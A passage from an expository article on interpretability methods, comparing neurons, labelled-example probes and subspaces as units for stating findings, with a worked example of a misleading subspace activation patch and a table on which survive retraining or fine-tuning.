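One measure of overlap between two $k$-dimensional subspaces is the trace of $P_1P_2$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by $k$, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the orthogonal projections onto the subspaces. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and about $k/d$ by chance in a space of $d$ dimensions. For two-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the chance value is about 0.003, so a high overlap would be strong evidence of a match. But the region that Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features occupy is so large that placing a concept somewhere in it narrows down the concept's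 direction very little. Evidence on smaller subspaces is older and comes mostly from image models. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same directions within them.

An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread from July 2024 suggests that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions. But a subspace supports fewer claims than a feature. It has no firing threshold, so there are no firings to count. Removing the weekday plane removes all seven days, and $P$ doesn't indicate where Monday lies within it. Finding Monday requires labelled Monday sentences, which turns the subspace into a kind of probe. The choice of $k$ also matters because a large enough subspace will contain almost any concept.

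An edit inside a subspace can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from another 2024 paper by Makelov and coauthors, which a small example can reproduce. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for Mary and −1 for Anna, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would respond strongly to any other value. A researcher takes an Anna activation, (−1, 0), and replaces only its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the one from a Mary activation, (1, 0):

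$$(-1, 0) - (-0.5, -0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the model's answer changes, even though the model doesn't normally take the name from the diagonal. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the name. Replacing both numbers gives (1, 0) and has no effect, so repeating an edit on a larger subspace is a useful check.

### Which survives which change?

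The three alternatives differ most when somebody trains a new model.

| Finding stated as | New SAE seed | Fine-tuned model | Newly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Unaffected | Same number, usually a similar role | Number meaningless; about 1% to 4% have a close counterpart in small models |
| Labelled examples | Unaffected | Fit the probe again | Fit the probe again |
| Subspace | Unaffected if computed from activations, but may shift if built from SAE features | Can be reused if the axes have barely moved | Needs a fitted rotation or new labelled data |

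Labelled examples are the only option that needs no matching in any column. They are text, so they still work when the new model has a different number of dimensions or tokenizes text differently. If the new model doesn't represent the concept in a form that a simple probe can read, the probe's accuracy on held-out examples will drop, which makes the failure visible.

Rotating a stored direction can sometimes replace refitting it. McCann's rotation transfers steering vectors, as well as dictionaries, between separately trained models. The same rotation $R$ would turn a subspace's projection matrix $P$ into $RPR^\top$.

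The best choice therefore depends on the finding. A safety monitor that must work across several generations of models is better defined by examples, because its purpose is known in advance. If a laboratory will only fine-tune a model, a circuit in it is easier to maintain as a list of neurons. A subspace suits concepts such as days of the week and colours, for which any single direction would be arbitrary. A large dictionary is better than any of these for finding unexpected concepts, although labelled neurons may come to compete with it.
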